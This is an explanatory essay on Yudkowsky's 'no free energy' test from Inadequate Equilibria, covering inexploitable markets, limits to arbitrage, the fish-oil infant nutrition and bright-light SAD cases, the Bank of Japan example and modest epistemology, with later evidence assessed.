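# "No free energy": Yudkowsky's test for whether an opportunity is really unexploited

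## How competition removes easy gains

"No free energy" is a rule of thumb for judging opportunities that look too good to still be available. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book about when people can expect to do better than the experts and institutions around them. Its second chapter, "An Equilibrium of No Free Energy", extends the idea of efficient markets from finance to science, medicine and other things people compete over.

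Yudkowsky's test for an opportunity that seems unexploited is to consider who competes for it, whether they could take it, and whether they would keep the gain. If many capable people want it and nothing stops them, you have probably made a mistake. If something does stop them, or hardly anyone is looking, the opportunity may well be real.

"Free energy" is a metaphor for gains that competitors want and could take now. Yudkowsky pictures a horde of hungry organisms that eat whatever energy is within reach, so that none is left lying about. (The free-energy principle in neuroscience is unrelated.)

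An old joke about economists illustrates the same idea. One economist spots a $20 bill on the pavement, and another replies that it can't be real, because somebody would already have picked it up. Yudkowsky asked twenty youngish people whether they had ever found a $20 bill on the street. Five had, one of them twice, so it makes sense to pick one up if you see it. But a bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York for several hours is probably fake or glued down, even if it looks identical, because thousands of people have had a chance to take it.

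### Prices you cannot predict

Stock markets are among the most competitive places to look for easy gains. Hedge funds hire physicists, pay them for results and give them enormous computers. Any trader who finds an underpriced share can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up and removes the error. The efficient markets hypothesis, which Paul Samuelson and Eugene Fama developed independently in the 1960s, is the idea that market prices fully reflect all available information (Lo, 2007, *Efficient Markets Hypothesis*). Yudkowsky prefers a definition that an individual can apply, in which a market is efficient if you cannot predict its average price change from what you know.

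A price can swing widely even when its average expected change is zero. A share with a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put has an expected gain of $3 and an expected loss of $3, so nobody profits on average by buying it or betting against it. Even the likely direction can be predictable. A share with a 90% chance of gaining $1 and a 10% chance of losing $9 will probably go up, but its average change is still zero. Big swings are therefore no sign that a market prices shares or bets badly. When a new poll moves the price in an election market, traders have adjusted to new information.

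Efficiency in this sense depends on the observer. Yudkowsky's analogy is a superintelligent AI system that estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate will be off by some amount, but you have no grounds for saying it is 10% too low, since the system could also have taken into account any reason you could think of. Most of us are in the same position with a share price, but a company insider with unpublished news or the very best fund managers may not be.

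Economists would qualify the claim by saying that you cannot predict an average return beyond the normal reward for risk. Everyone knows that shares rise on average over the decades, but this does not refute the hypothesis, because the rise compensates investors for holding something that might halve in value. Miller (1979), in *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory*, sets out the standard argument that speculators buy before an expected rise and sell before an expected fall until the only predictable movement left is a steady upward drift that roughly matches the risk-adjusted rate of return. An apparent bargain may therefore be normal compensation for a risk you haven't noticed. Yudkowsky guesses that the hypothetical uncle who tripled his money on one internet stock was taking hidden risks, and that in another year he would have lost half as much as he gained.

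### Overpriced houses, few underpriced ones

Traders can correct a low price by buying, but to correct a high one they need a way to profit from a fall, which short-selling provides. A short-seller borrows a share, sells it, buys one back after the price has dropped, returns it to the lender and keeps the difference. The sale also adds to supply, which pushes the price down towards what short-sellers think the share is worth.

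A price can stay visibly wrong when nobody can sell short. Yudkowsky's real-life example is Color Labs, a photo-sharing start-up that raised $41 million, including $20 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia. Commenters on the forum Hacker News predicted that it would fail. It did, and its team went to Apple for $7 million. The commenters couldn't profit from their prediction because there was no way to short a start-up's equity.

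Houses have the same problem, as Yudkowsky shows with an invented town called Boomville. Of its 100,000 houses, 10,000 have come up for sale in the past year or so. About 20,000 optimists believe that prices there can only go up, while 10,000 better-informed investors suspect that the local shale-oil business may collapse and bring house prices down. The optimists bid against one another for the 10,000 houses until the price is high enough that half of them give up. The sceptics can decline to buy, but this barely lowers the price because few or none of them would have bought anyway. If each sceptic could borrow a house and sell it, there would be 20,000 houses for the 20,000 optimists and no bidding war, but they can't do this. Anyone who already owns a house in Boomville can do well by selling it, but only once, and outsiders can't correct the price by making the same sale over and over.

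Suppose a house goes on the market for clearly less than it will fetch later. Any of a great many investors can correct this error simply by buying the house, so it sells quickly or they bid its price up. Boomville therefore has many overpriced houses and very few underpriced ones. This makes it hard for even clever buyers to make money there, though careless buyers can easily lose it.

Yudkowsky calls such a market *inexploitable*. A system is inexploitable when you cannot knowingly get much more of some resource than your competitors do, even if the system's prices or results are plainly wrong. Every efficient market is inexploitable in money, but an inexploitable market need not be efficient. Boomville's house prices, for example, will predictably fall, but no outsider can profit from the prediction. This reasoning is more useful than a general faith in markets because it tells you which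 kind of error to expect. A house buyer has reason to check the asking price independently and to be suspicious of an apparent bargain.

### Two prices for one election

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, at one point priced Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60%, while BetFair, a larger international market, had her at 80%. On paper, you could buy a Clinton share on PredictIt for 60 cents and a Trump share on BetFair for 20 cents, and collect a dollar whichever of them won. That is a return of 25% on 80 cents, nearly without risk.

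Yudkowsky looked into it. As an American he could bet only on PredictIt, which charged 10% of profits and 5% on withdrawals and capped each contract at $850. He would also owe 28% federal and 9.3% state income tax on any gains. He put his expected gain at not much more than $30, and the figure is easy to reproduce:

- $850 buys about 1,417 shares at 60 cents, which pay $1,417 if Clinton wins.
- PredictIt takes $57 of the $567 profit, then $68 when the remaining $1,360 leaves the account.
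- Tax on the $510 of profit left after PredictIt's first cut comes to $190, if the withdrawal fee is not deductible.
- That leaves $1,102. At BetFair's odds of 80% it is worth about $881, or $31 more than the stake, if a loss brings no tax relief.

And $31 is only the average. Clinton lost, so the actual bet would have cost him the whole $850.

The rules that made the price gap hard to exploit also kept it open. Without them, Yudkowsky argues, traders would have bought Clinton on one site and Trump on the other until the prices met. Some of the barriers probably mattered more than others. PredictIt's fees come to about 9 cents on a 60-cent share that pays out, less than half of the 20-cent gap, so fees alone would have left room for a profitable trade. The cap kept any one trader from moving the price much, and the national restrictions kept most people from trading on both sites. Anyone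 who finds a similar gap should expect that whatever keeps it open will also limit their own trades.

### The chance that a real gain would survive

The book makes this argument in words. The formula below is a reconstruction of it from Bayes' rule, and Yudkowsky does not use it himself. Let *p* be the probability you would give to the opportunity's being real before considering that nobody has claimed it. Let *s* be the chance that a real opportunity of this kind would still be unclaimed when you came across it. Then the probability that it is real, given that it is still there, is

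*ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

An apparent prize may be unclaimed because it is real and nobody has taken it, which has probability *ps*, or because it was never real, which has probability 1 − *p*. The formula assumes that an illusory prize always remains unclaimed, since there is nothing to take.

| Chance *s* that a real gain would survive | Result if *p* = 0.5 | Result if *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
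| 0.001 (Grand Central) | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 (a nearly deserted street) | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The top row explains the advice about Grand Central. Someone who is 99% sure of what she sees should still think the bill is probably not a real one that she could just take, because crowds have walked past it for hours. In the bottom row, it hardly matters that nobody has taken the bill.

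In terms of odds, the rule is to multiply the prior odds by *s*. Since *s* cannot be more than 1, the fact that a prize is unclaimed never counts in its favour. Learning that nobody competes for it only preserves your existing confidence, which has to come from direct evidence about the prize itself. This assumes that fakes always remain. If they tend to disappear too, as when a cleaner sweeps up every bill, real or not, the multiplier becomes *s* divided by the fraction of fakes that would remain, and being unclaimed counts less against the prize.

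The rest of the test estimates *s*, which depends on more than the size of the crowd. *Activation Energies and Uncertainty* (whpearson, 2017), a reply to the chapter, borrows a second idea from chemistry. Many reactions that release energy need a spark first, and many profitable ventures, such as a new rocket company, need a large outlay before they return anything. Gains behind such a barrier can go unclaimed for a long time, especially when nobody knows how high the barrier is or how large the gains are. The barrier raises *s*, but it also reduces the net gain, because the outlay has to be subtracted. According to the post, if you see lots of easy energy, the start-up cost or the uncertainty is probably greater than you think.

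### What economists already had

Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no standard term for markets that are inefficient but inexploitable. He doubted that the idea was new, and noted Edward Miller's 1977 observation that efficiency requires short sales. He was right that it wasn't new, and it had names, though none seems to have become standard.

Miller's 1977 argument is essentially Boomville with shares in place of houses. When investors disagree about what a share is worth and the pessimists cannot sell it short, the optimists set the price. Miller named the general case in *Bounded efficient markets* (1987) and worked it out at length in a chapter for Fabozzi's *Short Selling* (2004). Informed investors keep a price between a lower limit, where they would start buying, and an upper limit, where short-selling would become profitable. If the two limits coincide, they hold the price at one correct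 level, as in the ordinary efficient market.

The gap between the limits depends on how long an error takes to come to light. Short-sellers often earn no interest on the money from the sale, so each month of waiting costs them money. If investors could earn 1% a month elsewhere, an error that will come to light next month can inflate a price by only about 1%, plus trading costs, before shorting becomes profitable, while an error that will stay hidden for years can inflate it by much more.

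Miller drew much the same practical lesson as Yudkowsky. He called investing a "loser's game", one you win by avoiding mistakes, and compared it to picking apples from a pile where a few have worms. He also gave the example of houses, which are inspected for termites just before purchase. But he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about profits, and thought some investors could make money by shorting. In his illustration, an unmanaged portfolio earns 10% a year and careful analysts earn 12%, mainly by avoiding overpriced shares. A bounded market in Miller's sense is therefore a little more exploitable than Boomville.

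Two other economists made the same distinction. Rubinstein (2001), in *Rational Markets*, called a market "minimally rational" if its prices are not what rational investors would set but it still offers no abnormal profits. He thought developed markets do better than that. Richard Thaler, in remarks reported by Knowledge at Wharton, split market efficiency into "No Free Lunch", meaning that it is hard to make money, and "Price Is Right". He largely accepted the first but considered it a fallacy to infer the second from it.

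*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes a different obstacle. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. In textbooks, it needs no capital and carries no risk. The paper's example is two identical contracts for German government bonds, priced at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys the London contract and sells the Frankfurt one will profit when the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must pay the exchange 5,000 marks at once, and one who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss.

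It gets worse when the money belongs to someone else. Clients who do not understand the trade see only that it is losing, and they take their money out. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that starts with *F* and invests *D* of it at price *p*₁ is left, when the price moves to *p*₂, with

*F* − *aD*(1 − *p*₂/*p*₁),

where *a* measures how strongly clients react to results. Take a fund with $100 million, all of it invested, and *a* = 2. A 20% fall in price costs the fund $20 million in losses and another $20 million in withdrawals, just when the asset has become a better buy. Something like this happened with American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many value investors bought as the prices fell, lost most of their funds and had to sell, and some were gone before the recovery.

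This is a problem for the Boomville argument, which implies that cheap things don't stay cheap. The bank shares were too cheap, and if professionals can run out of money while holding a bargain, bargains might also survive for years. Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*, tested both overvalued and undervalued shares. If risk keeps professionals away, mispricing should be stronger among shares with large unpredictable swings of their own. They found strong support for this among overvalued shares and none among undervalued ones, which is the asymmetry that Boomville predicts. The evidence on Miller's own mechanism is more mixed. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, in *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns*, found that shares on which analysts disagree more went on to earn higher returns, whereas Miller's argument implies lower ones. Disagreement among analysts may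 therefore be a poor guide to which shares are overpriced. Their result does not apply to houses, which sceptics cannot sell short at all.

Finance researchers had therefore worked out most of these ideas before 2017, and in more detail. Barberis and Thaler (2003), in *A survey of behavioral finance*, treat limits to arbitrage and psychology as the field's two building blocks. But all of this work measures gains in money. Yudkowsky's definition of inexploitability allows other units, such as citations, prestige or effective treatments for an illness, and a system can be hard to exploit for one of these and easy to exploit for another. For example, researchers who compete fiercely for citations may leave a useful treatment untested for years, and someone who only wants to get well can try it.

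## Why a large benefit can stay unclaimed

Yudkowsky calls a system *inadequate* when it leaves a useful treatment untested. Inexploitability is measured in one unit, such as money, while adequacy needs two because it describes how well a part of society turns one thing into another. For example, medicine is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if somebody has already taken every obvious opportunity to do so. If such an opportunity remains, medicine is inadequate at that rate, though it may still be adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $1,000.

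A system can be both inadequate and inexploitable. Its members may compete so hard for money and prestige that a newcomer can't easily get either, while cheap ways to save lives go unused.

### Researchers, funders and citations

Yudkowsky explains how a large benefit can stay unclaimed with a simple model of academic research, in which every project needs a researcher and a funder. Researchers want citations, and there are enough researchers that somebody will almost certainly take any clearly visible chance to earn two citations per day of work, such as 80 citations for 40 days. That threshold is far above the average return. If researchers typically earn 10 citations for a year's work, two a day is about fifty times better.

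Suppose that the funders are purely benevolent and will pay for any project that produces a year of healthy life (a quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY) for $100 or less. Every project that meets both this threshold and the one for citations goes ahead. But a project that would produce 1,000 QALYs per dollar can still go undone because it would earn too few citations.

Just a few researchers who care more about health than citations can soon end the worst of this kind of neglect. One can take on the project, which funders will gladly pay for, and a second can take the next best, at perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar.

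Suppose the funders want prestige instead, which Yudkowsky measures in "microHawkings". He supposes that some funder will always pay $50,000 to be associated with Stephen Hawking. If a project would produce 100 QALYs per dollar but no citations or prestige, an altruistic researcher can't find anyone to pay for it, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher to do it.

Even here, an altruistic researcher and an altruistic funder could do the project if they found each other, and a researcher who can afford to work unpaid may not need a funder. The neglect therefore lasts only if such people are rare or have trouble meeting. Yudkowsky thinks they have trouble meeting because academia matches researchers with funders much less efficiently than a stock market matches buyers with sellers. For the same reason, some projects that would bring plenty of citations and prestige may also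 go undone.

### Intravenous fat for infants

The book's main real-life example is intravenous nutrition. Some newborns have too little working bowel to digest food, so doctors feed them through a vein until the gut grows. For decades the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil, and many of these infants developed liver disease. Fish oil seemed to help. *The Use of Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion* (Chang, Puder and Gura, 2012), a review from Boston Children's Hospital, dates its use against this disease to 2004. But according to Yudkowsky, Boston Children's was still the only American hospital that could provide it in 2012, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines. By 2016 a doctor could apply for emergency permission to use Omegaven, a fish-oil product, on a child who already had liver damage.

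Yudkowsky sorts the obstacles into three kinds, and admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary.

Sometimes the people who make a decision do not benefit from it. A large trial of fish oil would have helped infants, but it would have done little for the researchers who ran it, because journals and universities reward discoveries more than confirmations. A doctor who used an unapproved formula could lose her job, and a hospital that kept her on could face a lawsuit. Changing the incentives can solve this problem. Yudkowsky's earlier example was infections from central lines (tubes into large veins). By his figures, these infections killed 60,000 Americans a year, although a five-item checklist that included hand-washing could prevent at least half of them. Hospitals ignored such precautions for years. By 2015 many had adopted them and infections had fallen by 43%, probably in part because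 the Affordable Care Act had tied federal payments to hospitals' infection rates.

Sometimes the people who decide can't tell whom to trust. The owner of a good used car can't prove it is good by saying so, because the owner of a bad one would say the same. Someone who knew about the problem with the infants' formula faced a similar difficulty. Many people want the public's attention for their causes, and few listeners know enough about fats to recognise a warning that deserves it.

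The remaining obstacle, which Yudkowsky considers the most important, is a bad Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Buyers use the classified-ads site Craigslist because the sellers are there, and sellers use it because the buyers are there. Everyone might prefer a better site, but the first person to switch would find it empty. Yudkowsky thinks prestigious journals keep their position in much the same way. Universities hire people who publish in them, so the best scientists send their papers there, which keeps the journals prestigious. If those journals reject replications, a scientist who does replications anyway harms her career.

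The medical claims have held up only in part. Yudkowsky took his figures from a popular diet book, which put the death rate on soybean oil at 30% by age four. It also described a trial in which 18 of 49 infants on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. A later review, *Pathogenesis and Management of Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease* (2025), also reports better outcomes on fish oil. In one study, children who switched to fish oil recovered normal bile flow at 6.8 times the rate of those who didn't, and fewer died or needed transplants. But the plausible range runs from 1.7 to 27.8 times, and because the comparison group consisted of earlier patients, other improvements in care could explain some of the difference. In another study, 75% of infants recovered on fish oil and only 6% on soybean oil, but the soybean group received two to three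 times as much fat, and high doses of fat may themselves harm the liver.

The cause is also less clear than Yudkowsky suggested. He blamed too much omega-6 fat and too little omega-3. According to *Parenteral Nutrition-Induced Cholestasis in Neonates* (2013), the main suspected cause is plant sterols, which soybean oil contains and fish oil does not. *Harnessing algae oil as a sustainable DHA source for parenteral nutrition* (2025) adds infections, excess glucose and the lack of food in the gut. Some infants develop the disease on a mixture that already contains fish oil. In *Fish Oil Monotherapy for Intestinal Failure-Associated Liver Disease on SMOFlipid* (2020), 11 of 15 such infants recovered on fish oil alone, though there was no comparison group. Soybean oil probably did harm, but it is unlikely to account for all the deaths.

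The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven in 2018, the year after the book came out and 14 years after doctors began using fish oil for this disease. The delay fits Yudkowsky's view that the system was slow, but he had also argued that a big replication study would not be enough to fix the problem. According to the 2025 review, evidence that fish oil was safe and effective led to the approval, so the system was more responsive to evidence than he thought. Specialists have accepted Omegaven as a treatment, but they still do not recommend it for intravenously fed patients without liver disease, because data are lacking and it contains little of some essential fats.

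### Cooking better omelettes

People who notice that a system works badly often conclude that they could easily beat it. Yudkowsky calls this the *Free Energy Fallacy*. In his example, a system that is supposed to cook omelettes cooks terrible ones, so a talented cook decides to make better omelettes and take over.

This usually fails because the people in the system are competing for something else. In the academic version, researchers need all their hours to get into prestigious journals, so they have none to spare for the new recipe. The journals favour papers that look technically difficult or come from famous institutions. Funders have thousands of other applicants, many of whom look safer. A better omelette might help a researcher who was already doing well on all these counts, but it can't make up for falling short on them.

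The cook can still make herself a good breakfast, but she can't easily turn her skill into grants, publications or fame, because many other people want those and are better at getting them.

### Six questions to ask

The book doesn't set out its test as a checklist, but its reasoning comes down to six questions:

1. In what unit is the gain? Money, citations and relief from an illness attract different competitors.
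2. Who competes for it? Many people would like to see a disease cured, but far fewer organise their careers around curing it.
3. Can they see it? They may lack the knowledge, or the opportunity may be too new.
4. May they act on it? Drug laws, betting limits and the lack of short-selling can all stop people who see a gain from taking it.
5. Would they keep the gain? Someone who pays for a trial of a cheap, unpatented treatment bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit.
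6. Does the same blockage stop you? The betting limits that kept the gap open between PredictIt and BetFair applied to Yudkowsky too.

Questions 1 to 5 help you estimate the chance that a real gain would still be unclaimed. Question 6 is about whether you could take it yourself.

### A flat with 130 light bulbs

Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder (SAD), a depression that returns every winter. The standard treatment is to sit for 30 minutes a day in front of a lightbox that delivers 10,000 lux (a measure of how much light reaches a surface). By 2014 she had tried a small lightbox for an hour a day without success, but a stay in Chile, where there was more sunlight, had worked. Yudkowsky thought the obvious next step was more light, so he put 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, for about $600.

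A sceptic might say that if this worked, somebody would already be selling it. Yudkowsky supports the objection with an estimate of the market. About 7% of people have severe SAD, and lightboxes help around half of the patients tested. That leaves roughly 3% of Americans, or 9 million people, without an effective treatment. If each spent about $1,000, the market would be worth $9 billion.

The sceptic is asking about profit, while Yudkowsky wanted relief for one person, Brienne. Plenty of people look for ways to make money, but no large group of specialists competes to invent unusual alternatives to lightboxes, let alone to help her. The idea was easy to think of, which supports the sceptic, but a company that paid to prove it worked would have struggled to profit because patients could buy ordinary bulbs anywhere. Yudkowsky also needed no grant, licence or journal to hang bulbs in his own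 home.

He also searched online for evidence that he was wrong and found none. Later he bought a used $6 collection of papers on SAD, which seemed to contain no experiments above 10,000 lux and none with all-day light like the roughly 2,000 lux in his flat. Even then, he would have bet only at close to even odds that no researcher had tried such lighting. His guess that American shops might be overcharging for bulbs did turn out to be wrong. The cheap ones he ordered from Hong Kong were dim and had poor colour, so he bought the expensive ones.

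Brienne's symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015. They improved only partly in 2016, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. Yudkowsky expected the treatment to work often enough to be worth trying for other people with severe, treatment-resistant SAD, but said he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. Her case can't show how reliably it works, because she was only one patient and knew what treatment she was getting. Trying it still made sense, since failure would have wasted $600 and some work, and the alternative was to spend four months in Chile.

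### What researchers had tested, and what they found later

Yudkowsky had missed a fairly common Swedish therapy that was about as bright as his flat. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rastad, Ulfberg and Lindberg, 2011) describes the "light rooms" that Swedish researchers developed for treatment studies in the 1980s and 1990s. Patients sat in them each morning for ten days and read or talked in evenly spread light of about 1,500 to 6,000 lux. In one survey, 39 of the 99 psychiatric departments that responded offered this treatment.

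Using very bright light at home for most of the day does seem to have been new. Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2021) ran the first trial of this, reported in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*. They found four earlier studies of light rooms for SAD, none of which used more than two hours a day or compared the rooms with lightboxes. They suggest that nobody had tried all-day light at home because it cost too much before LEDs became cheap. If so, the benefit went unclaimed less because of bad incentives than because the treatment had only recently become affordable.

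Yudkowsky had not tried to interest a researcher in his result, because he assumed the obstacle was something deeper than a lack of ideas. But Sandkühler and colleagues got the idea from his book, and he helped them raise the money. The non-profit Centre for Effective Altruism and a private donor paid for the trial. Willing researchers and funders could therefore find each other, at least once the book had made the idea known.

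The researchers randomly assigned 62 patients to a bright room or a lightbox for four weeks. The bright-room group hung 40 to 70 LED bulbs at home, at a cost of about €350, and spent at least six hours a day under them. The researchers measured symptoms with a standard questionnaire, and patients averaged 27 points at the start.

| | Bright room | Lightbox |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 32 |
| Average time per treatment day | 6.75 hours | 0.6 hours |
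| Light at the eye | about 1,400–1,800 lux | 10,000 lux at 20 cm |
| Average improvement (95% confidence interval) | 11.6 points (8.5–14.7) | 13.2 points (9.8–16.7) |
| Patients with headaches | 5 | 1 |

Both groups improved a lot, and about a fifth of each recovered fully. The trial was too small to show which treatment was better. It also had no placebo group, and many people with SAD improve under almost any lamp. In an earlier trial described in *BioClock* (2025), 61% of patients recovered under bright light and 32% recovered under dim light. The newer trial also did not specifically include patients whom lightboxes had failed, the people Yudkowsky had in mind. It therefore shows that people can use the treatment at home, but not that it works better than a lightbox or helps when a lightbox doesn't.

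It is also unclear whether more light would help. Within the bright-room group, patients with above-average brightness improved by 16.7 points and the rest by 8.9. But brightness depended on the size of the room and where people hung the bulbs, so the two sets of patients may have differed in other ways. The bright-room group received roughly twice as much light per day (brightness multiplied by time) as the lightbox group but improved no more. Meesters, Dekker and colleagues (2011), in *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light*, found that 750 lux of bluish light worked as well as 10,000 lux of ordinary white light. However, the meta-analyses cited in *BioClock* show the largest benefits for SAD at 2,500 lux or more. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, have planned another comparison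 with lightboxes, using lamps whose parallel beams light a whole room more like the Sun does.

### You can invent a blockage for anything

If you want to believe in an opportunity, you can nearly always think of a reason why everyone else has missed it. Yudkowsky concedes that it is trivial to argue that almost any system is inadequate, and says that finding one thing to mock is not enough. The financial system is broken in many ways, but you still can't double your money by trading large American shares. Even a correct explanation of what stops others from taking an opportunity is no evidence that the gain is real.

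Yudkowsky thinks people should usually look at a system to find out whether it is broken. The theory is mainly useful for people who see the failure but then dismiss it because they assume somebody must have fixed it already.

He also suggests testing an explanation against other things it predicts. For example, the cynical claim that parents don't really care about their babies could explain the infants' deaths, but it also predicts that very few parents would go to great lengths to save them. In fact, while it was illegal to sell Omegaven across state lines, some parents drove for hours every month to collect it from Boston. Once one cause accounts for a failure, blaming another requires separate evidence.

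Yudkowsky's other advice is to bet real money and take the result seriously. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, after experiments had ruled out 90% of its possible mass range. If each part of the range was equally likely, that evidence cut the odds tenfold, so someone who started at 9 to 1 in favour of the particle should have ended at roughly even odds. Yudkowsky doubted that theoretical physics deserved a starting confidence as high as 9 to 1. Physicists then found the particle in the remaining 10%. He decided that they could predict such things better than he had thought, became more confident in dark matter and dark energy, and stopped making bets of that kind.

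## Whether to trust your own verdict

Anyone who applies the test may misjudge whether an institution is blocked. Yudkowsky opens his book with a case in which he thought he had judged better than the Bank of Japan.

For an earlier paper, Yudkowsky wanted to know how fast a fully developed economy grows. He refused to use Japan's figures because he thought its central bank was creating far too little money. A friend asked how he could know this, given that Japan also had an ageing population, few women in work and heavily regulated markets, and that experienced economists presumably ran the bank. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't worked it out himself. He had read blogs by economists such as Scott Sumner, had seen some of these bloggers make correct predictions, and found their argument sound as far as he could follow it.

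He also saw no reason why the bank had to be right. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody else could change the money supply. Traders who knew the policy was bad had already marked down Japanese shares, so an outsider couldn't profit from knowing it too. Trading wouldn't have corrected the policy either. Japanese governments had pressed the bank to create more money, and it had refused. An expensive mistake could therefore last for years. Yudkowsky concluded only that it wouldn't be very surprising if the bank was wrong, or if it was right. Ordinary evidence, such as a good argument from an economist with a good record, could then settle the question.

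### What happened after 2013

Less than a month after that exchange, the bank, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and pressure from Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, began buying huge numbers of bonds with newly created money. According to Yudkowsky, Japan's real GDP (its output adjusted for inflation) had been trending downward but immediately grew by 2.3%. He took this as proof that a lack of money had been holding the economy back.

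Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, compared this account with official data. Output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. There was also no sustained inflation until 2022, although the bank was aiming for 2% a year. Prices did jump in April 2014, but almost certainly because sales tax rose. Himino (2025), the bank's deputy governor, said in *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy* that real GDP had grown steadily since 2004, apart from temporary falls during the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic.

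Barnett broadly agreed with Sumner's views and did not argue that the bank had been right to create so little money. One reader replied that because inflation stayed low, the bank had never really carried out the policy Yudkowsky wanted, so his prediction was untested rather than false. Barnett was willing to accept that the bank hadn't gone far enough, but he thought the prediction had still been tested, because if the old policy had been costing Japan trillions of dollars, even a partial correction should have had large effects.

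Sumner himself then commented that he believed Kuroda's policy had raised real output for a time, citing rising share prices and unemployment, which fell well below its level in the 2006 boom. Japan's working-age population was also shrinking faster than before, so merely keeping output on its old trend was an achievement. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. But he called the figure of trillions of dollars excessive, and said that in the long run creating money does not change how much a country produces.

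The bank published a review of 25 years of its policy in December 2024. *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing* (Haba, Izawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the estimates of the bank's staff. The staff used a large model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without the new policy, and compared this with what did happen. They estimated that from 2013 to mid-2023, the policy raised the level of real GDP by an average of 1.3% to 1.8%, and annual inflation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

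These figures help to reconcile Barnett with Sumner. If the effect built up evenly from zero and averaged 1.5% over ten years, it would have reached 3% by the end. That is about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would be hard to see on a graph. But Japan produces roughly $5 trillion a year, so the gain over the decade still comes to roughly $650 billion to $900 billion. A bolder policy might have achieved more, and the old policy had done damage before 2013, so the total cost could have run to trillions. The estimates don't establish this, though, and they fall far short of the sudden recovery that Yudkowsky described.

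The bank was also assessing its own work. In *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, its governor, Ueda (2024), said that the measures had pushed up activity and prices "to some extent" but that the size of the effect was uncertain. In *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) report the bank's finding that the policy was not effective enough to anchor inflation at 2%. Kiuchi (2025), who sat on the bank's policy board for five years from 2012, complained that the review hardly measured side effects such as distorted bond markets. He thought the underlying problem was weak productivity growth, which a central bank can't fix. Yudkowsky's friend had raised a similar doubt.

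### Whether the bank could err and whether an amateur could tell

The case involves two separate claims. The first, that a central bank can make a costly mistake and persist in it, has held up fairly well. The bank's governors had the incentives Yudkowsky described, and the bank itself later estimated that creating more money did some good.

The case counts against Yudkowsky's other claim, that an amateur can tell when this has happened. He may well have picked a good economist to trust, but he misjudged both the size of the problem and the evidence that it had been solved. A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that Sumner wanted central banks to steer *nominal* GDP, output measured in current prices. Nominal GDP did start to grow faster under Kuroda, but Yudkowsky pointed to real output instead and got its earlier trend wrong. Barnett concluded that a reader can find the right expert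 and still misunderstand what the expert says.

Barnett found the mistake by looking up official statistics, which fits Yudkowsky's own advice to spend most of your time on the subject itself, such as Japan's interest rates, rather than on who is likely to be reliable. A few minutes checking the GDP figures would have improved Yudkowsky's example more than general self-doubt would have.

### The case for deferring

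Yudkowsky's opponents think you should give your own verdict much less weight. He calls their view "modest epistemology". His most extreme example is the software developer Hal Finney, whom he quotes as taking the majority view by default on most issues. Finney reasoned that the average person would be right more often by adopting the most popular opinion. He allowed exceptions only for good and convincing reasons. He did not count his own opinion seeming sound as one of them.

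Gregory Lewis, a doctor who defended modesty in a 2017 essay, defers to experts rather than to everybody. He holds that your confidence in a claim should follow that of your epistemic peers and superiors, meaning people at least as likely as you to get the question right. He thinks your own conviction should count no more than any other peer's.

Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have discussed all the evidence about one tree, and Adam is still 80% sure that it is an oak, while Beatrice is only 40% sure. A bystander who knew nothing else would settle on 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis argues that Adam should do the same. Adam may protest that he finds the shape of the leaves convincing, but his 80% already takes the leaves into account, so he would count them twice if he leaned back towards his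 own view because of them.

The argument gets stronger as the number of peers grows. If each person's guess has a typical error of *σ*, and the guesses are independent and centred on the truth, the average of *n* guesses has a typical error of *σ*/√*n*. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

Experts in the same institution are rarely independent, though. They may share a theory, or an employer who dislikes dissent. If the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard formula for the error of the average is

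*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With *ρ* = 0.25, the average of a hundred experts has an error of about half of *σ* instead of a tenth of *σ*, and adding more experts barely helps. This is one way bad incentives weaken the case for deference. The hundred experts still do better than a lone outsider, unless the outsider's typical error is less than half that of a single expert.

Lewis similarly argues that people who dismiss experts as biased must also explain why their own judgment is better. Economists may let their politics influence their conclusions, but so may amateurs, who also know less economics. Even if a whole profession is unreliable, that may only mean people should defer to a different group. Lewis suggests showing experts any evidence they haven't seen. Their reaction is a fair test of how strong it is.

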